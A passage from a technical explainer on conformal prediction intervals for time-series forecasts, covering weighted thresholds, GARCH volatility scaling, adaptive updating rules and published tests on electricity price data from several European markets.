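If the scores are also independent, dᵢ is at most 2δᵢ − δᵢ², where δᵢ is the distance between the distributions of the i-th score and the new one. In the jump example, δᵢ is 0.48 for every error from the calm period, so dᵢ is at most 0.73. If all calibration errors predate the jump, the bound allows coverage to fall by up to 73 percentage points, while the actual fall is 48 points, from 90% to 42%. A forecaster cannot compute the bound without knowing how the distribution changed.

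The bound is mainly useful for showing what reduces the loss. A good scale function reduces it because the bound applies to scores, not raw errors. If the predicted error size has risen to 2, the normalised scores after the jump have a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 3, and δ falls from 0.48 to 0.19. Likewise, drift in an input that does not affect the forecast errors adds nothing to the loss.

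The bound also shows that a series can be far from exchangeable yet lose little coverage. Suppose a coin's chance of heads alternates between 49% and 51%. With enough tosses, a statistician could distinguish this sequence from any exchangeable one, but swapping one pair of tosses hardly changes its distribution, so the loss is at most 4 percentage points.

### Giving recent errors more weight

The threshold can also count recent errors more heavily. Each calibration error gets a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and the new case gets a weight of 1. Dividing each weight by the total gives that error's share. Since the new error is unknown, the method treats it as infinite. The threshold is the smallest calibration error for which the shares of all errors no larger than it sum to at least 1 − α. With equal weights, this is the ordinary rank rule. The bound multiplies each dᵢ by its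 share, so observations unlike the new one weaken the guarantee only slightly if their weights are small.

A common choice is wᵢ = ρʲ for an error from j days ago, with ρ (rho) slightly below 1. Suppose ρ is 0.95 and the trader's four largest errors came in the last four days: 20 euros yesterday, 30 the day before, and 16 and 14 on the two days before that. Yesterday's error has 7.4% of the total weight, the 30-euro error 7.0%, and the new case 7.8%. For an 80% interval, the threshold is 20 euros, because errors up to 20 have 85% of the weight and errors up to 16 have only 78%. With equal weights, the threshold would be 14 euros.

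For a 90% interval, the weighted threshold is 30 euros instead of 20. It would be 30 even if the four large errors were the oldest in the set, because the interval can leave out at most 10% of the total weight and the new case's share has risen from 5% to 7.8%. As the history grows, this share falls towards 1 − ρ but stays above it, so a finite interval requires ρ to be greater than 1 − α. With ρ = 0.95, a 99% interval is always infinite.

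The choice of ρ therefore trades speed against stability. For a history of 364 days, 60 of them after the jump from 1 to 3, the results are:

| Weights | Largest loss allowed by the bound | Approximate coverage | Equally weighted errors that would be as stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 61 points | 54% | 364 |
| ρ = 0.99 | 39 points | 79% | 189 |
| ρ = 0.95 | 3 points | 90% | 39 |

For slow drift, the bound is 2ε/(1 − ρ), where ε is the most the distribution can move in a day. If ε is 0.0002, the loss is at most 4 percentage points with ρ = 0.99 and 0.8 with ρ = 0.95. In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues also recommend giving recent data more weight.

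Barber and colleagues tested ρ = 0.99 on 3,444 half-hourly observations of the electricity transferred between two Australian states from 1996 to 1999. Transfers were noisier in the middle of this period than at either end. The 90% intervals came from full conformal prediction with a linear regression:

| Method | Coverage | Width | Coverage after shuffling | Width after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
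| Equal weights | 85.2% | 0.565 | 89.9% | 0.639 |
| Weighted threshold | 89.0% | 0.606 | 90.8% | 0.652 |
| Weighted threshold and weighted regression | 89.3% | 0.527 | 90.8% | 0.663 |

Weighting the threshold recovered most of the lost coverage by widening the intervals. Weighting the regression as well improved the forecasts, which made the intervals narrower than the original ones. When the researchers shuffled the data to make them exchangeable, weighting widened the intervals by 2% to 4%. The paper does not resolve how to choose the weights well.

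### Volatility models as scale functions

Econometricians have modelled changing variance since 1982, when Robert Engle proposed a model in which the variance of the next error depends on recent squared errors. Tim Bollerslev extended it in 1986 to GARCH, whose standard version, GARCH(1,1), is

sₜ² = ω + a eₜ₋₁² + b sₜ₋₁²,

where sₜ is the predicted standard deviation for day t, eₜ₋₁ is the previous day's error, and ω (omega), a and b are estimated coefficients. The term with a makes the scale react to the latest error, and the term with b makes it change gradually.

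With ω = 0.05, a = 0.1 and b = 0.85, the long-run variance is ω/(1 − a − b) = 1. If the scale is 1 and the next error is 3, the predicted variance rises to 0.05 + 0.1 × 9 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.8 and the scale to 1.34. The 90% half-width becomes 2.21. If the standard deviation of the errors has risen to 3, this interval covers 54% of outcomes, compared with 42% before the update. If the standard deviation stays at 3, the average predicted variance reaches about 4 after five days, a scale of about 2.

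However, the scale does not reach 3. The recursion keeps pulling the predicted variance back towards its long-run value of 1, so the average predicted variance levels off at 0.95/0.15 = 6.3, a scale of about 2.5. Coverage would stay at 83% or less until the forecaster re-estimated the coefficients or raised the threshold.

If an isolated error of 3 occurs while the true standard deviation is still 1, the next interval is 34% too wide, and the excess in the estimated variance takes about two weeks to halve.

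A GARCH scale can serve as σ̂ in normalised conformal prediction, with the threshold still taken from ranked scores. Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, go further and replace the ranking step. Their method works with forecasters that already predict quantiles:

1. Summarise the forecaster's predicted quantiles for each time as a single standard deviation.
2. Divide each past error by this standard deviation.
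3. Fit a GARCH-type model to the results, together with an error distribution that may have heavy or skewed tails.
4. Multiply the forecaster's next standard deviation by the GARCH scale, and take the ends of the interval from the fitted error distribution.

They tested it on three pretrained models (Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM) that forecast new series without being fitted to them. The data were bike rentals in Washington, the flow of the Colorado River, electricity demand in New York State and nitrogen dioxide levels in Pasadena. The target was 80% coverage up to 16 steps ahead. To see whether coverage held up throughout, Cho and Matteson computed it over every run of 100 consecutive forecasts and took the typical (root mean square) deviation from 80%. The deviations for Chronos at one to four steps, in percentage points, were:

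| Data | Chronos's own intervals | Adaptive conformal inference | Quantile tracking | Volatility-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 7.9 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 5.1 |
| Colorado River | 8.9 | 19.2 | 17.7 | 6.2 |
| Electricity demand | 8.0 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 5.7 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 8.0 | 15.7 | 10.2 | 6.4 |

Perfect 80% intervals with independent misses would score 4 points by chance, so the volatility-corrected intervals are fairly close to the best possible result. They had the smallest deviation in nearly every combination of data set, model and horizon. On the river data, they were narrower than the forecaster's own intervals, with a median width of 938 cubic feet per second against 1,056. On the bike rental data, they were slightly wider.

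Using a GARCH model gives up the distribution-free guarantee, because coverage now depends on whether that model and the fitted error distribution are right. This weakness appeared at longer horizons and higher coverage targets, because GARCH forecasts soon return to the long-run variance. For 95% intervals on the river data, adaptive conformal inference became competitive at longer horizons.

The test did not include a conformal method that ranks GARCH-scaled errors, so we can't tell from it whether dropping the ranking step was necessary. Some of the variation in error size was also predictable, since the bike forecasts had larger errors every summer, when demand peaks. An ordinary scale function could learn that pattern from the month.

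### Adjusting the threshold after each miss

Other methods react to misses without considering the cause of the change. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced the update of the working miss rate from the section on calm and volatile days, αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ). The interval uses the 1 − αₜ quantile of the calibration scores.

Its guarantee concerns the long run. After T forecasts, the share of misses differs from α by at most

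(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT),

whatever process generates the data. The proof takes two steps:

1. If αₜ falls below 0, the interval is infinite and cannot miss, so the next update raises αₜ. If it rises above 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so the next update lowers it. The working rate therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
2. Adding up the updates gives αₜ₊₁ = α₁ + γ × (tα − number of misses so far). Since the left side is bounded, the number of misses cannot stray far from tα.

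With a starting rate of 0.1 and the step size that Gibbs and Candès used, γ = 0.005, the bound is 181/T. For a year of daily forecasts, it allows a deviation of up to 50 percentage points, which is too large to be useful in practice. Guaranteeing a deviation of at most one point requires 18,100 forecasts, which is nearly 50 years of daily data or about two years of hourly data.

This guarantee is weaker than the usual one because it applies only on average over the stream of forecasts, as *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out. A forecaster with no skill could satisfy it by issuing an infinite interval on nine days and an empty one on the tenth.

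Adaptive conformal inference also depends on the errors in its calibration set. Suppose all 364 calibration errors predate the jump in standard deviation from 1 to 3, and the largest is 3. An interval of ±3 covers only 68% of the new errors. With γ = 0.005, the working rate falls close to zero after about 50 days. After that, the method can average one miss in ten only by giving infinite intervals on about two days in three. In practice, new errors join the calibration set and shorten this phase.

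Quantile tracking avoids that dependence by updating the threshold itself:

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(errₜ − α),

where η (eta) is the step size. *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) derives this rule from the loss that trains a model to predict a 90% quantile. The slope of that loss is 0.9 when the score is above the threshold and 0.1 in the other direction when it is below, so each update is one small step towards the quantile.

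With η = 0.1, a miss widens the half-width by 0.09 and a hit narrows it by 0.01. After the jump, the half-width has to grow from 1.645 to 4.93. Even if every forecast missed, this would take 37 days. In fact, misses become rarer as the interval widens, so progress slows down:

| Days after the jump | Average half-width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.65 | 42% |
| 57 | 3.29 | 73% |
| 100 | 3.85 | 80% |

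Adding up the updates shows that by the time the half-width reaches 4.93, the trader has had (4.93 − 1.645)/0.1, or about 33, more misses than a one-in-ten rate would give, however long the half-width takes to get there. Doubling η halves the number of extra misses but makes the interval fluctuate more when the market is steady.

Neither rule uses the size of a miss, so errors of 3 and 30 widen the next interval equally, whereas GARCH responds to the squared error. Cho and Matteson prove that after a sufficiently large jump in the error variance, if the first new error is typical of the new regime, the next GARCH interval is closer to the correct width than one from quantile tracking with a fixed step. In the example, after an error of 3, GARCH reduces the gap of 3.29 by 0.56, and quantile tracking reduces it by 0.09.

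A common improvement is to multiply η by the range of recent scores. If the largest score in the past few weeks is 7 and the smallest is near zero, the step is 0.7 instead of 0.1, and the 57 days in the table shrink to about eight. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023) adds two more terms from control engineering. One widens the interval when accumulated misses exceed the target, and the other forecasts the next score from past scores, so the threshold can increase ahead of a seasonal rise in scores.

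These rules have several settings, and different settings can give similar coverage but different interval widths. In *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran 343 such controllers on the same simulated forecasts. With a target of 90%, all had coverage between 90.1% and 90.9%. The average width was 0.360 for a standard controller and 0.348 for the narrowest. Their method, which averages the controllers' thresholds with weights that favour narrow intervals and few misses, had an average width of 0.352. This is only 2% narrower than the standard controller, but the method does not require choosing the best settings in advance. In their rolling results, coverage can still deviate from the target over short periods, especially after abrupt changes.

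### Choosing the step size

Updating helps when errors are persistent but slightly hurts when they are not. In the simulation by Zaffran and colleagues with strongly correlated errors, a 90% interval covered only 72.6% of values and missed long runs of consecutive ones. Adaptive conformal inference raised coverage to 90% with γ = 0.01 and 92% with γ = 0.05. The larger γ responded sooner to these runs but produced more infinite intervals.

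For exchangeable scores, Zaffran and colleagues prove that updating lengthens the intervals roughly in proportion to the step size γ. With normal errors and a 99% target, the increase is 1.6% for γ = 0.03 and 3.4% for γ = 0.05. In their simulations, the best step size first rose and then fell as the correlation increased, because with very persistent errors a small step already gives most of the benefit and keeps the intervals more stable.

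Updating also works with normalised scores. The scale function follows predictable differences between days, and the update corrects the overall level. Gibbs and Candès combined the two to build prediction intervals for the squared daily returns of stocks. They divided each forecast error by the GARCH forecast and compared each new score with the previous 1,250. With a fixed miss rate, coverage over two-year periods strayed far from 90% on four of the 12 stocks, most visibly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With updating, two-year coverage stayed within the range that chance alone would produce.

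### Calibrating on similar past days

If the market has been through a volatile regime before, errors from that time may be more useful for calibration than last week's. The intervals can then be calibrated on past days that resemble today, much as in Mondrian calibration but without groups fixed in advance.

Heurich, Granz and Landgraf (2026), in *RareCP*, train a model to find them. For each past forecast, the method stores the 64 values of the series that preceded it and the signed error that followed. When a new forecast arrives, it proceeds as follows:

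1. Several small networks, called experts, each compare the recent history with the stored ones and pick the most similar cases.
2. Each expert gives its cases weights according to similarity.
3. A further network decides how much each expert counts, so that different experts can specialise in different regimes.
4. The lower and upper ends of the interval come from weighted quantiles of the selected signed errors.
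5. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the miss rate after each outcome.

The training objective is a smooth version of the Winkler score. Heurich and colleagues tested the method on GIFT-Eval, a public forecasting benchmark, with an 80% target. They used four point forecasters, three of them pretrained models and the fourth ARIMA. Averaged over the four, the Winkler scores (divided by each series' standard deviation) and coverage were:

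| Calibration | Score, 10 data sets | Coverage | Score, 22 data sets | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.80 | 79% | 1.15 | 77% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 0.76 | 80% | 1.11 | 80% |
| RareCP | 0.64 | 80% | 1.06 | 74% |

On the ten data sets, RareCP scored about a fifth better than equal weighting at the same coverage. The researchers tuned its settings on earlier data from these ten sets and reused them unchanged on the larger collection, where its advantage shrank and coverage fell six points short. On that collection, the strongest pretrained models did better with their own built-in intervals, scoring as low as 0.78.

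Specialising by regime contributed little of the gain. When the researchers added the components one at a time, a learned similarity measure improved the score by 13.9% over equal weights, and keeping only the most similar cases added 4.6%. Using several experts instead of one added 2.1%, and the miss-rate updates added 1.0%.

RareCP learns its similarity measure from the same errors that later set the interval. This breaks the rule that the score and weights must be fixed before calibration, as Heurich and colleagues acknowledge. They reused the errors because a separate split would leave too little data for learning. The method therefore has no finite-sample guarantee, and its coverage has to be judged from tests like these.

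### Weighting errors by regime

Oancea (2026), in *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals*, starts from normalised scores, with a random forest as the scale function, and builds each past score's weight from four factors multiplied together:

- Recency, as in the weighted threshold above.
- A classifier's estimate of how much more common such conditions are now than in the past.
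- The distance between the past inputs and today's.
- The similarity of regimes.

For the last factor, a mixture model estimates the probability that each day belongs to each regime. If today has a 20% probability of being calm and an 80% probability of being volatile, a past day with probabilities of 10% and 90% gets a factor of 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74, while a day with 90% and 10% gets 0.26. The method then updates the miss rate, averaging over several step sizes, to correct for whatever the weights fail to capture.

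Multiplying four weights can leave only a few errors with meaningful weight. The method therefore widens the range of inputs it treats as close until enough errors contribute, and if that fails, it drops the distance weight. On the shorter monthly series, this happened for about half of the predictions.

Oancea tested the method with a 90% target on 48 economic series. They comprised inflation in the euro area and the 27 EU countries, 13 American economic and energy series, and seven daily financial series. Every method used the same point forecasts:

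| Method | Average coverage | Lowest coverage on any series | Series below 85% | Average rank by Winkler score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regime-aware | 89.0% | 80.7% | 10 | 3.10 |
| Fully adaptive | 88.3% | 80.8% | 12 | 2.73 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 88.4% | 79.5% | 12 | 4.38 |
| Strongly adaptive | 86.8% | 75.0% | 20 | 2.19 |
| Rolling window | 84.1% | 65.5% | 24 | 5.52 |
| Fixed split | 78.1% | 52.4% | 30 | 5.56 |

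The fully adaptive method averages over several step sizes, and the strongly adaptive one runs several updating rules over periods of different lengths. The fixed split keeps its threshold unchanged, and on the worst series its 90% intervals contained barely half of the outcomes.

The regime-aware method had the most reliable coverage, but its lead over the fully adaptive method, which has no regime model, was small and not statistically significant. It also had some of the widest intervals. During the inflation surge of 2021 to 2023, its intervals for Germany and Romania widened sooner than those of the fully adaptive method, which lost coverage in the transition. But on the 28 inflation series, the strongly adaptive method had a better average rank by Winkler score than the regime-aware method, 1.14 against 2.57.

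Oancea's breakdown shows that the four weights account for only a small part of the reliability. In seven simulated scenarios with known kinds of change, including one that switched between regimes, the regime-aware method kept its coverage close to 90%, but it never had the best Winkler score and had the worst average rank of the seven methods compared. The added weights probably brought more noise than information in these simulations, because a simple update could follow the changes.

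### When a separate threshold for each horizon is enough

Some series change too little for these adjustments to be worthwhile. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (Sabashvili, 2026) compared eight methods on more than 3,000 monthly sales series from several countries and industries. Automatically selected ARIMA models produced forecasts up to 12 months ahead, and the intervals targeted 90% coverage. Split conformal prediction with a rolling calibration window and a separate threshold for each horizon had the best Winkler scores.

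Adaptive conformal inference also reached 90% coverage. In the first round of tests, its Winkler score did not differ significantly from those of the split method and ARIMA's own normal-distribution intervals. When Sabashvili added more series to separate the three, the split method ranked first, the normal intervals second and adaptive conformal inference third.

The conformal option in Nixtla's StatsForecast package, EnbPI and sequential predictive conformal inference all had coverage below 90%. Sequential predictive conformal inference had the lowest. It trains a model to predict the quantiles of the next error from the latest errors, which helps only if the errors contain a pattern of the kind that ARIMA models are designed to remove.

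Long horizons also put methods that learn from misses at a disadvantage. It takes a year to find out whether a 12-month-ahead forecast missed, and monthly data provide only 12 outcomes a year at each horizon. Sabashvili used every method's default settings, so a better-chosen step size might have narrowed the gap.

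## Tests on electricity price forecasts

Electricity prices combine most of the difficulties described so far. Storage is scarce, so when demand is high relative to available generating capacity, expensive power stations set the price for everyone. Zaffran and colleagues note that French prices reached 800 euros per megawatt-hour in autumn 2016, compared with an average of about 40 in 2019. Prices also follow daily and weekly cycles, with lower prices at night and at weekends. They can fall below zero when wind and sun are plentiful and demand is low, so forecasters cannot simply take logarithms to even out the variance.

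Extreme prices can change while the typical price changes little. Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026) report in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* that the median price in the British day-ahead auction stayed within a band of about 18 pounds from 2023 to 2025. Over the same period, the highest price of the year rose from 260 to 620 pounds, and the number of hours with negative prices rose from 86 to 149.

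Part of this volatility is predictable. In the British data for 2023 and 2024, prices were negative only in hours when forecast demand minus forecast wind and solar output was below 5 gigawatts. When this difference was 30 gigawatts or more, 40% of prices exceeded 150 pounds. Traders have these forecasts before the auction closes, so a scale function can use them.

### Three markets and three forecasters

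Kath and Ziel tested normalised conformal prediction on three series of hourly prices:

- 182 days of Nord Pool, the Nordic day-ahead auction, in the second half of 2013.
- 831 days of the German intraday market, where trading continues until shortly before delivery, from June 2014 to September 2016.
- 365 days, ending in December 2013, from the Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2014 (GEFCom), whose organisers never named the market.

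They refitted the models every day on the latest 330 days, with a separate model for each hour and the random split described earlier.

Three models produced the point forecasts: the lasso (a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients and drops unhelpful inputs), nearest-neighbour regression and a support vector machine. Their inputs included the price at the same hour one, two and seven days earlier, the previous day's highest, lowest and last prices, and indicators for Saturday, Sunday and Monday. The German models also used forecasts of demand and wind output, and the GEFCom models also used demand forecasts. The scale function had the same inputs, so it could, for example, predict larger errors on Mondays or after a day of extreme prices.

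The main benchmark fitted the same forecaster on all 330 days and used a quantile of its absolute in-sample errors as the half-width. The results for 90% intervals were:

| Market | Forecaster | Normalised: coverage | Normalised: Winkler score | In-sample errors: coverage | In-sample errors: Winkler score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nord Pool | Support vector machine | 90.3% | 9.4 | 93.3% | 10.8 |
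| Nord Pool | Lasso | 89.5% | 10.8 | 93.1% | 11.2 |
| Nord Pool | Nearest neighbours | 90.0% | 11.2 | 95.9% | 13.3 |
| German intraday | Support vector machine | 90.2% | 30.1 | 90.4% | 28.7 |
| German intraday | Lasso | 90.0% | 26.5 | 90.8% | 26.7 |
| German intraday | Nearest neighbours | 89.4% | 49.6 | 89.4% | 41.3 |
| GEFCom | Support vector machine | 86.2% | 67.5 | 82.1% | 89.2 |
| GEFCom | Lasso | 87.7% | 52.0 | 87.3% | 57.3 |
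| GEFCom | Nearest neighbours | 85.4% | 142.7 | 85.4% | 146.5 |

On Nord Pool, the normalised method had close to 90% coverage and a better score with every forecaster. With the support vector machine, it narrowed the average interval from 8.3 to 6.7 euros. On the German market, it barely helped with the lasso and did worse with the other two forecasters. On GEFCom, it improved the score with every forecaster, but coverage stayed below 90%.

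In-sample errors usually give intervals that are too narrow, but on Nord Pool they gave intervals that were too wide, probably because prices there were less volatile in the test period than in the preceding months. The evidence is a naive benchmark in the same study, which predicts the price from the day before or the week before and has no parameters to fit, so overfitting cannot shrink its past errors. Its 90% intervals covered 95.6% of prices on Nord Pool, 91.2% on the German market and 83.4% on GEFCom, so volatility probably rose on GEFCom and changed little on the German market. Normalising helped most on Nord Pool and GEFCom, which fits its purpose of adjusting intervals to changes in volatility.

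Kath and Ziel also tested, for each hour of the day, whether misses occurred at the right rate and whether a miss on one day was unrelated to a miss on the day before. On Nord Pool with the support vector machine, the normalised intervals passed the miss-rate test at 23 of the 24 hours and the joint test of both properties at 18, compared with 16 and 13 for the intervals from in-sample errors. On GEFCom with the lasso, the normalised intervals passed the miss-rate test at 22 hours but the joint test at only nine, which suggests that misses tended to fall on consecutive days.

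For 50% intervals, normalising gave a worse Winkler score than using in-sample errors in six of the nine combinations of market and forecaster. It also widened the 50% intervals on average in the trader's example.

### Symmetry, sampling and normalisation

The normalised method differs from a simple quantile of signed in-sample errors in three ways. It uses absolute errors, which makes the interval symmetric. It takes errors from a random held-out sample, which Kath and Ziel call sampling. And it divides each error by its predicted size. They tested all eight combinations of these ingredients with three forecasters, three markets and two target levels, which makes 144 runs. The Winkler scores of the 90% intervals, for the forecaster that did best with the normalised method in each market, were:

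| Errors | Divided by predicted size? | Nord Pool, support vector machine | German intraday, lasso | GEFCom, lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, in-sample | No | 11.1 | 28.2 | 72.6 |
| Absolute, in-sample | No | 10.8 | 26.7 | 57.3 |
| Signed, held-out | No | 11.1 | 28.3 | 70.7 |
| Absolute, held-out (split conformal) | No | 11.1 | 28.4 | 70.8 |
| Signed, in-sample | Yes | 21.6 | 61.2 | 256.4 |
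| Absolute, in-sample | Yes | 9.6 | 26.4 | 57.6 |
| Signed, held-out | Yes | 20.2 | 62.8 | 84.7 |
| Absolute, held-out (normalised conformal) | Yes | 9.4 | 26.5 | 52.0 |

Using absolute errors instead of signed ones, which makes the intervals symmetric, was the most consistently helpful choice. With in-sample errors and no normalising, it gave a better 90% score in all nine combinations of market and forecaster. Kath and Ziel attribute this to the errors being nearly symmetric. With held-out errors, it made little difference except for the nearest-neighbour forecasts.

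Among the symmetric intervals, plain split conformal prediction had a worse 90% score than absolute in-sample errors in all nine combinations, by 2% to 24%. This is probably because splitting leaves less data for both fitting the model and calibrating the intervals.

When the errors were out-of-sample, normalising improved on plain split conformal prediction in eight of the nine combinations, by 27% for GEFCom with the lasso. When they were in-sample, it helped in only three. This fits the earlier argument against fitting the scale function on the errors used for calibration.

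Dividing signed errors by their predicted size failed badly. On the German market with the support vector machine, it made the 90% intervals almost three times as wide as the normalised conformal ones. Kath and Ziel blame the construction, in which a negative predicted error can flip the sign of a score, although they had taken absolute values to prevent this. This explanation seems incomplete. If errors are nearly symmetric, the 95% quantile of the signed scores should be close to the 90% quantile of the absolute ones, so ranking the two sides separately should not triple the width. Gangwar and colleagues also normalised the errors and treated the two sides separately, and their solar intervals improved. The failure therefore probably comes from this implementation rather than from signed scores in general.

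Kath and Ziel conclude that sampling and normalising help only in some cases, and advise energy companies to run the same comparison on their own market.

### What the design favours

The effect of normalising is easier to see in the comparison with plain split conformal prediction, because the main comparison, with in-sample errors, changes both the scale and the source of the errors. The scale function was also fitted to in-sample errors instead of out-of-fold ones, which put it at a disadvantage.

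The other main benchmark was quantile regression averaging (QRA), which uses quantile regression to predict each end of the interval as a weighted sum of several models' point forecasts, plus a constant. With a single forecast ŷ, for example, the regression might give 0.85ŷ − 2 for the lower end and 1.2ŷ + 4 for the upper end. A forecast of 50 euros then becomes an interval from 40.5 to 64, and a forecast of 150 becomes 125.5 to 184. The interval can therefore widen as the forecast price rises, without a separate scale function. According to Agrawal and O'Sullivan, the top two teams in the price track of the 2014 competition used variants of QRA.

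In Kath and Ziel's tests, the 90% QRA intervals covered only 80.9% of prices on Nord Pool, 83.3% on the German market and 87.4% on GEFCom. Their Winkler scores were 10.2, 31.5 and 48.6, compared with 9.4, 26.5 and 52.0 for the best normalised intervals. QRA had the best (lowest) score on GEFCom despite its low coverage.

However, they trained QRA on only eight weeks of data, compared with 330 days for the conformal method. Eight weeks contain 56 prices for each hour, so about three fall beyond each end of a 90% interval. The regression estimates weights for three forecasts from these few extreme prices, and intervals that fit such a small sample closely tend to be too narrow for new days. Low coverage in this test is therefore weak evidence against QRA in general.

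Kath and Ziel picked the best normalised model in each market by its score on the test data, which slightly biases the comparison towards conformal prediction. They did not test whether the differences in Winkler score could be due to chance.

Replacing extreme prices with estimated ordinary ones before fitting worsened the results by about 5% to 10%, so the spikes stayed in the data.

### German and Spanish prices through the energy crisis

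*Postprocessing of point predictions for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices* (Lipiecki, Uniejewski and Weron, 2024) compares interval methods using the same point forecasts, so any difference in score comes from the method. The data are German and Spanish day-ahead prices from June 2019 to December 2023, a period that includes the pandemic and the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. German prices fell to −500 euros in one hour of July 2023.

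The forecasts came from LEAR, a linear regression that uses the lasso to choose among about 250 inputs, such as past prices, forecasts of demand and renewable output, and fuel prices. The researchers refitted it every day and averaged its forecasts over four training periods of different lengths. They then turned the averaged forecast into a full predictive distribution in four ways:

- QRA, with the averaged forecast as its only input.
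- Conformal prediction with absolute held-out errors from successive days, without normalising.
- Isotonic distributional regression, which they applied to each of the four forecasts separately before averaging.
- A normal distribution with the standard deviation of recent errors, as a benchmark.

Each method used the latest 28, 56, 91 and 182 days for calibration, and the researchers averaged the four resulting distributions.

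Isotonic distributional regression assumes only that no quantile of the price distribution falls as the forecast rises. Suppose four days in the calibration period had forecasts of 40, 50, 60 and 70 euros and prices of 38, 65, 55 and 80. The second price is higher than the third, so the method pools those two days. For any forecast between 50 and 60, it predicts 55 or 65 euros with equal probability. For a forecast of 45, it averages the distributions for 40 and 50, which gives 38 euros with probability 1/2 and 55 and 65 euros with probability 1/4 each. The spread can therefore differ between low and high forecasts, and the distribution can be lopsided, but it never gives probability to a price higher than those in the calibration period.

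The researchers graded the distributions with the continuous ranked probability score, which averages the quantile regression loss over the 99 percentiles. Lower is better. For Germany the results were:

| Method | June 2019–2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 1.41 | 4.37 | 10.88 | 4.64 |
| Conformal prediction | 1.37 | 4.40 | 10.86 | 4.58 |
| QRA | 1.35 | 4.19 | 10.65 | 4.42 |
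| Isotonic distributional regression | 1.42 | 4.39 | 10.93 | 4.34 |
| Average of the last three | 1.31 | 3.97 | 10.20 | 4.22 |

Conformal prediction scored little better than a normal distribution, ranging from 3% better to 1% worse across both countries and all four periods. QRA beat conformal prediction in seven of these eight cases, by 1% to 5%, and scored better on the outermost percentiles in all eight. Much of this advantage probably arises because QRA intervals can widen with the price, whereas the conformal intervals had the same width for every forecast at a given hour.

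Isotonic regression was the best single method in both countries in 2023, when prices calmed down after the crisis, and in Spain its score was 7% better than that of the conformal method. This is probably because it bases its distribution for a low forecast mainly on past days with low forecasts, while the conformal method still includes the large errors from the expensive months. In 2021 and 2022, when prices kept rising above earlier levels, isotonic regression was worse than conformal prediction in the outermost percentiles.

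Averaging the three distributions improved the score by 4% to 10% over conformal prediction alone in every case. The researchers measured each method's contribution as the average improvement in score from adding it to the combination. Isotonic regression contributed most and conformal prediction least. But conformal prediction took 10 to 15 seconds to process the whole test period, compared with 10 to 15 minutes for QRA.

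Lipiecki and colleagues do not report coverage, so their results cannot show whether the conformal intervals met their targets. They also did not test normalised scores, which could have allowed the interval width to vary.

### French prices in a calm year and in a crisis

Zaffran and colleagues tested split conformal prediction on French day-ahead prices for 2019, using random forests for the point forecasts and aiming for 90% coverage. The intervals covered more than 90% of prices, even with daily refitting. They explain that 2019 had few price peaks, while the calibration errors still included errors from earlier peaks. The version that never updated its model or threshold exceeded the target by more.

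Adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the miss rate after each outcome, gave the narrowest intervals with correct coverage at step sizes of both 0.01 and 0.05. Updating had mainly restored lost coverage in the simulations, but here it narrowed intervals that were wider than necessary. A version that combines many step sizes, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose one, also gave narrower intervals than the method without updating, but its coverage was slightly too high.

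Dutot and colleagues found the opposite problem when they forecast French prices for 2020 and 2021 with several kinds of quantile model. Without calibration, only quantile random forests and an additive model (a sum of smooth curves, one or more for each input) reached the target coverage before September 2021, and no model did afterwards. In their point forecasts, the influence of fuel prices rose sharply at that time and the influence of expected demand fell, so the relationship between inputs and prices had changed as well as the size of the errors.

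Taking scores from successive forecast origins recovered most of the lost coverage, as described in the section on calibration errors. Calibrating each model this way and then combining the models' intervals with weights based on recent performance significantly outperformed every other approach.

### Irish prices and a simulated battery

*Conformal Prediction for Electricity Price Forecasting* (O'Connor, Bahloul and colleagues, 2025) compared seven interval methods, using four forecasters, on Irish data from 2019 to 2022. The data covered the day-ahead market and the balancing market, where the grid operator corrects imbalances close to real time. Average prices were about the same in both markets, but their standard deviation was 65 euros in the balancing market and 37 in the day-ahead market.

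For 80% intervals in the day-ahead market, five of the methods had these Winkler scores:

| Forecaster | Quantile regression | Split conformal | EnbPI | Sequential predictive | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 57.0 | 64.2 | 51.5 | 56.2 | 54.3 |
| LEAR | 62.0 | 36.3 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 39.4 |
| Gradient boosting | 29.9 | 30.4 | 32.8 | 31.3 | 29.8 |
| Random forest | 33.7 | 30.8 | 32.1 | 31.7 | 30.0 |

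The ensemble averages the interval endpoints from quantile regression, EnbPI and sequential predictive conformal inference. It had the best average score, 38.4, just ahead of the two conformal methods designed for time series. However, the two weaker forecasters dominate the average scores. With the two stronger ones, gradient boosting and random forests, plain split conformal prediction beat both time-series methods.

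Quantile regression fell short of 80% coverage with every forecaster, while the conformal methods mostly reached it. In the balancing market, the conformal methods again had the most reliable coverage, but all three had worse average Winkler scores than the other four methods because the extra coverage did not make up for their wide intervals. The best Winkler score there was 107.3, from quantile regression with gradient boosting, compared with 115.8 for split conformal prediction with the same forecaster.

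O'Connor and colleagues also simulated trading with a battery, buying electricity when forecast prices were low and selling when they were high. They averaged the returns of two strategies, one making a single trade per period and the other trading often, and used only the two best forecasters. Split conformal prediction earned the least of the seven methods, 16,821 euros in the day-ahead market and 4,952 in the balancing market. The ensemble earned the most, 19,430 and 10,574 euros. Quantile regression earned 19,131 and 9,873 euros despite its low coverage, so correct coverage did not lead to higher profit. The simulation leaves out transaction costs and the effect of the battery's trades on prices.

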